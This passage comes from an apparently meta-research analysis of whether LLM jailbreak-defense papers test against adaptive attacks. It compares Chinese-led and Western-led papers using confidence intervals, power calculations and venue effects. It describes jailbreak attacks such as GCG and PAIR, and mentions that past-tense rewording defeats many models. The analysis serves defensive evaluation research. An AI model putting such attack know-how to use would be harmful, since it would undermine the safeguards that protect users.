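| Loose (level 2 and up) | 4 of 4, 100% (51–100%) | 4 of 4, 100% (51–100%) | 8 of 8, 100% (68–100%) |
| Middle (level 3 and up) | 2 of 4, 50% (15–85%) | 2 of 4, 50% (15–85%) | 4 of 8, 50% (22–78%) |
| Strict (level 4) | 1 of 4, 25% (5–70%) | 0 of 4, 0% (0–49%) | 1 of 8, 13% (2–47%) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% Wilson intervals. For a share p of n papers, with z = 1.96, the interval is

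[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), has zero width when every paper passes, so four out of four would look certain. The Wilson interval avoids this. Both intervals assume a random sample, but these papers were not randomly sampled, so the true uncertainty is larger than these ranges show.

Robert Newcombe's method combines the two groups' Wilson intervals into one interval for the difference between them. At the middle threshold, the difference is zero, with an interval from 49 percentage points in favor of the Western papers to 49 in favor of the Chinese papers. At the strict threshold, the Chinese papers are 25 points ahead, with an interval from 28 points behind to 70 ahead. With four papers per group, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value below the usual 5% level only if all four papers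 in one group pass and none in the other do, so the sample is too small for the test to detect any smaller difference.

### Recounts

The table below shows how the results differ when one decision is changed at a time. Differences are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the Chinese-led papers have the higher rate.

| Change | Chinese-led, middle | Western-led, middle | Difference, middle | Difference, strict |
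|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | +25 |
| Hong Kong added to the mainland | 2 or 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | −10 or +10 | +20 or +40 |
| Company papers removed | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | −17 | +25 |
| Only security venues kept | 1 of 1 | No papers | No comparison | No comparison |
| Security venues removed | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 | −17 | 0 |
| Authors' own label instead of levels | 4 of 4 | 3 or 4 of 4 | 0 or +25 | Not applicable |
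| Two Peking University papers counted as one | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 | +17 | +33 |
| Maryland paper left out | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | +17 | +25 |
| GCG against a known defensive prompt counted as tailored | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +25 | +25 |
| Circuit Breakers raised to level 3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −25 | +25 |
| JBShield lowered to level 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

At the middle threshold, almost any change creates a difference between the groups, and which group is ahead depends on the change. Adding Hong Kong to the Chinese group could put either group ahead, because the only Hong Kong paper in the table, on Self-Reminder, has an adaptive evaluation that still needs a level. This is also the only change that could affect the result at the loose threshold, where a low level for Self-Reminder would put the Chinese group 20 points behind.

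The +25 in most rows at the strict threshold comes from JBShield alone, even though the results look steadier there. It disappears if a coder requires a stated budget for level 4 or leaves out security conferences. JBShield is also the only one of the eight papers from a security conference, so we can't separate the effect of country from that of venue in this sample.

All four Chinese-led papers call one of their tests adaptive, as do the papers from Maryland, Pennsylvania and Illinois. The label for Circuit Breakers has not been recorded yet. Counting by label would therefore credit seven or eight of the eight papers with adaptive tests, about twice as many as the middle threshold does.

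If running GCG against a known defensive prompt counted as a tailored attack, the two Peking University papers would rise to level 3, but a consistent coder would also have to raise RPO, the similar defense from Illinois. A coder who raised only the Chinese papers would get a difference of 50 points instead of 25.

Making two changes at once can shift the difference further. Removing papers from security venues and raising the level of Circuit Breakers leaves 1 of 3 Chinese papers against 3 of 4 Western ones, a difference of −42 percentage points. Merging the Peking University papers and leaving out the Maryland paper gives 2 of 3 against 1 of 3, a difference of +33 points. Each of these decisions is defensible, so anyone who makes them after seeing the levels can get the answer they prefer.

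### How many papers a comparison needs

If 5 of 10 papers pass a threshold, the Wilson interval runs from about 24% to 76%. If 50 of 100 pass, it still runs from 40% to 60%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) make the same point about attack prompts in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They use a slightly different method and calculate a range of 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes in 150 prompts.

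Comparing two groups takes more papers than estimating one rate, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 40% and 60%, this is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 papers per group. Distinguishing 30% from 70% takes about 21 per group, and distinguishing 45% from 55% takes about 390.

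These numbers are valid only if the papers are independent, but papers from one laboratory often share people, code and habits. The two Peking University papers, for example, share three authors and both ran 100-step searches. If we assume that each laboratory contributes two papers and that the correlation between them is 0.5, the required number rises by half, from 95 to about 143.

Coding every jailbreak defense that either group published in a given period would avoid sampling error, but it would take a lot of work and leave two problems that adding papers wouldn't fix.

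### Where each group publishes

One of these problems is composition. Suppose that 70% of defense papers at security conferences have an adaptive test, and 25% of those at language-processing conferences do. These figures are invented. Suppose also that the country makes no difference within either type of conference. A group with a share w of its papers at security conferences then has an overall rate of

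R = 0.70w + 0.25(1 − w)

In a group with 20% of its papers at security conferences, 34% of papers include an adaptive test, compared with 47.5% in a group with half of its papers there. A reader who picks a paper at random is therefore 13.5 percentage points more likely to find an adaptive test in the second group, but this doesn't mean that its researchers test more carefully than researchers in the first group who submit to the same conferences. A larger sample would only make that mistaken conclusion look more certain, since a study with about 205 papers per group would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

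The remedy is to calculate a rate for each type of conference and weight those rates by the same mix of conferences for both groups. If 35% of the papers in each group came from security conferences, both groups would have a rate of 41%. This method requires enough papers of each type from each group, but the worked sample has no Western paper from a security conference.

It is unclear how each country's defense papers are divided among conferences. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024. The United States produced the most papers on language models every year and China the second most, while Hong Kong had risen to fourth by 2024. Research interests also differed, with more work in China on models that combine images and text, and more in the United States on prompting. The two countries may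 also divide their defense papers differently among conferences, but Xia and colleagues did not count defense papers.

Publication date can have a similar effect. The number of papers in that study rose from 3,854 in 2023 to 7,109 in 2024. If one country's output grew faster, its papers would be newer on average, and their authors would have had more published attacks to choose from.

The 2027 call for papers for ACM ASIACCS, a security conference, discourages submissions that focus mainly on machine learning. If teams in Asia are more likely than others to consider ASIACCS, this policy could lead them to submit more of their defense papers to machine-learning or language-processing conferences.

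### Coding errors

The other problem is that coders make mistakes. Let π be the true share of papers with an adaptive test, s the share of those papers that coders recognize (their sensitivity), and f the share of the remaining papers that they wrongly pass. The measured rate is then

R = sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose coders correctly identify 80% of the papers with adaptive tests and wrongly count 10% of the others. If the true rate is 30%, they will report 0.80 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 31%, which is nearly right because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. If the true rate is 60%, they will report 52%. If these were the true rates for two groups, the reported difference would be 21 points instead of 30, so the groups would look more alike than they are even though the coders' error rates were the same for both.

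Unequal error rates can make the two groups look different when their true rates are the same. Suppose 40% of the papers in each group include an adaptive test, and coders wrongly count 10% of the papers that don't. If they recognize 90% of the adaptive tests in one group and 60% in the other, they will report rates of 42% and 30%. This could happen if one group more often puts such tests in an appendix, or if the coders read one group's language less well.

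Someone who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation with π = (R − f)/(s − f), which turns the 31% above back into 30%. Several people would need to recode a subsample carefully to estimate s and f for each group. The correction also widens the confidence interval, by a factor of 1/0.7 in this example, even before allowing for uncertainty about s and f. The correction would be pointless in the worked sample because one wrong code moves a group's rate by 25 points.

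### What conferences ask for

The sample provides no good evidence of a difference between the groups, but half of the papers in each group don't test against an attack tailored to the defense. One possible reason is that conferences don't ask for such a test.

The security conferences come closest to requiring tests against attackers who know the defense. USENIX Security asks for a threat model in all papers on machine learning security, including a description of the attacker, the parts of the system under attack, and how general and practical the attack is. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has almost the same rule and adds that the evaluation must be linked to the threat model. Neither conference mentions adaptive attacks. Authors can satisfy both rules by assuming an attacker who doesn't know the defense and testing against that attacker, as Mo and colleagues did when they kept their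 defensive prefix hidden in the main evaluation.

NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, asks reviewers whether experiments or theory support a paper's claims, but its reviewing guidelines don't mention adaptive attacks either. According to NeurIPS's *paper information checklist* (2026), claims should match the results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize". A reviewer could cite this against a paper that claims robustness after testing only fixed prompts. But NeurIPS tells reviewers in its evaluations and datasets track that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

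ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the main language-processing conferences, is the most likely to discourage a reviewer from asking for more tests. It tells reviewers to treat extra experiments as "nice-to-have" unless a claim depends on them, and authors can report reviewers who ignore this. The rule is sensible for most research, but a reviewer who wants an adaptive test has to argue that a claim of robustness depends on it. The ACL Rolling Review author checklist covers limitations, computing budgets and error bars but has no question about adaptive attacks.

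Authors also get little credit for a thorough test if they put it in an appendix, as some teams do with their adaptive tests. USENIX Security, ACM CCS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy don't require reviewers to read appendices. USENIX Security has also stopped accepting replication papers for 2027, so researchers who retest other people's defenses have one fewer place to publish.

The rules of the security conferences and NeurIPS come from their 2026 and 2027 editions, while ACL Rolling Review updated its author checklist for October 2024 and has revised its reviewer guidelines since. The sampled papers appeared between 2023 and 2025, so many of their authors may have faced different rules. Reviewers can also ask for an adaptive test when no rule requires one, and all eight teams went beyond fixed prompts. The IEEE symposium publishes a short list of reviewers' concerns alongside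 each accepted paper. Searching these lists would show how often reviewers complain about a missing or weak adaptive test, which would be better evidence than the calls for papers.

### The cost of adaptive attacks

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that testing language models takes far more computing power than earlier work on image classifiers did. Even the smallest models in common benchmarks have about 7 billion parameters. They add that adaptive tests take considerable human effort, because the best practices from image classification are generally no longer enough.

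Chao and colleagues reported that GCG takes 1.8 hours per request, so 100 requests would take 180 hours, or about a week. A team that adds a penalty for its own defense must also choose how heavily to weight it, and trying five weights on all 100 requests would take more than five weeks. Running the 100 requests once with ten times the standard budget, which the codebook accepts as large enough for level 4, would take two and a half months. PAIR needs much less computation. Beyer and colleagues count up to 60,000 passes through a model for each request, compared with 256,000 for GCG.

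Limited resources are therefore a good explanation for the lack of level 4 tests, but a poor one for the lack of level 3 tests. The Tsinghua team reached level 3 with four handwritten prompts. The attack that later broke JBShield needed about 40 search steps per prompt, which would take about 14 hours for 100 requests at Chao and colleagues' speed. These tests mostly required someone willing to think about how the defense might fail.

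Outsiders had broken more than 50 published defenses for image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues also predicted in February 2025 that this would not happen again with language models, because many researchers would lack the resources or incentive to retest other people's work. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses and broke most of them. The prediction was too pessimistic, although Nasr's team included researchers from three of the richest AI companies.

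### Whether language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a deeper explanation in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. An attack on an image classifier must cause a wrong label while changing the image only slightly. Because this goal and limit are clear, gradients can guide an automatic search to strong attacks. A jailbreak can use any text, and its goal is inexact because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Text also can't change by tiny amounts, so gradients are a much poorer guide. People come up with many of the best attacks instead, and defenders "cannot automatically search over strong, adaptive attacks" as they could with images.

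This would explain why several teams in the sample found that their tailored attacks did worse than the originals. Schwinn and colleagues describe a related difficulty. With images, researchers could check an evaluation by allowing the attacker unlimited changes. If the attack still failed, the attack was flawed, because replacing the whole image always works. A jailbreak search can already use any text and often fails even against an undefended model, so its failure against a defended one is hard to interpret.

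Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, so failing to find it would show a weakness in the search. They discuss the objection that artificial problems may not resemble real attacks. For example, people discovered that rewording a harmful request in the past tense defeats many models, which automatic searches had not found.

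Even without such a model, defenders can easily check that a larger budget doesn't make an attack less successful, and that a tailored attack does at least as well as the original. JBShield's evaluation fails the second check on two models, and its own results were enough to show this.

Rando and colleagues also consider the opposite view, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images because a classifier has to label every image correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never say. In *Position* (2026), the longer version of their argument, they accept that newer models may be harder to attack in ordinary cases but see barely any improvement against the strongest attackers.

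Defenders in 2026 have much better tools for automating attacks than the teams in the sample had in 2023, including searches like the one Nasr and colleagues used and the attack-writing agents in *Claudini*. People still did better than Nasr and colleagues' search, but the claim that defenders can't automate strong attacks has become less convincing.

### Small test sets and inconsistent methods

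A team can only improve an attack if it can tell whether a change helped. Beyer and colleagues found that common sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use 40 or 50 of them, sometimes without explaining how they chose them. By the formula above, telling a 20% success rate from 30% takes about 290 requests per attack. Running both attacks on the same requests reduces this number, but a team with 50 requests could still easily discard a better attack by mistake.

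Minor technical choices can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable setups, which differed in the formatting of the conversation, the numerical precision of the model, or the tokens that the search could use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It was 47% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). A team that changed both its attack and its setup could not tell which one had changed the success rate.

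Judge errors inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time. An attacker who collects 90 answers per request will appear to succeed on 84% of requests without any real jailbreaks. Such errors may explain part of the increase in measured success from a fixed test to a long search, and Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the answers by hand.

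Small test sets also have advantages, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. Such sets let poorer laboratories try more ideas, and 50 requests are enough to reveal a large effect. The re-attack on JBShield, for example, raised the number of successful requests against the full system from 0 to 27 out of 100. A team might therefore miss a modest improvement in its attack because of noise, but noise doesn't explain why a team never tried to tailor an attack to the defense.

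The three papers on evaluation problems are less independent than they look. Four people, including Leo Schwinn, worked on both the Schwinn et al. and Beyer et al. papers. All three teams are based at Western institutions, and none of the papers compares countries.

### Explanations that could differ by country

Teams in Wuhan and Maryland that submit to the same conference face the same rules, and they can use the same attack code and judges. Conference rules, the difficulty of searching over text, and noisy test sets can therefore explain why tests are missing from both groups of papers, but a difference between the groups is hard to explain without a cause that is more common in one of them.

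Computing power is one possible explanation, because US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Both Peking University teams ran GCG for 100 steps, while the Illinois team ran it for 500, as one would expect if the Chinese teams had less computing power. But the two Peking University teams share members, so the short searches may be one group's habit. Most of the models in the sample are also small enough to run on a single older processor. A chip shortage would matter more for level 4 tests, yet the only paper at that level is Chinese-led.

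Publication in Chinese-language journals could also explain a difference between the two groups. Reviewers at these journals could ask for adaptive tests more or less often than reviewers at international conferences, but we don't know which. None of the eight papers in the worked sample appeared in such a journal, so the journals can't explain any difference there. They could matter a great deal in a larger count if many of the Chinese-led papers came from them.

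Habits within research groups could also look like national differences. Students learn which tests to run from their supervisors and their laboratory's existing code. The four researchers who wrote SmoothLLM had also worked on the PAIR attack, and it would be odd to attribute their familiarity with attacks to working in the United States. If a few large laboratories produce many of a country's defense papers, those laboratories' habits could determine the country's rate. Researchers could check for this by giving each laboratory equal weight, however many papers it published, and seeing whether the difference remains.
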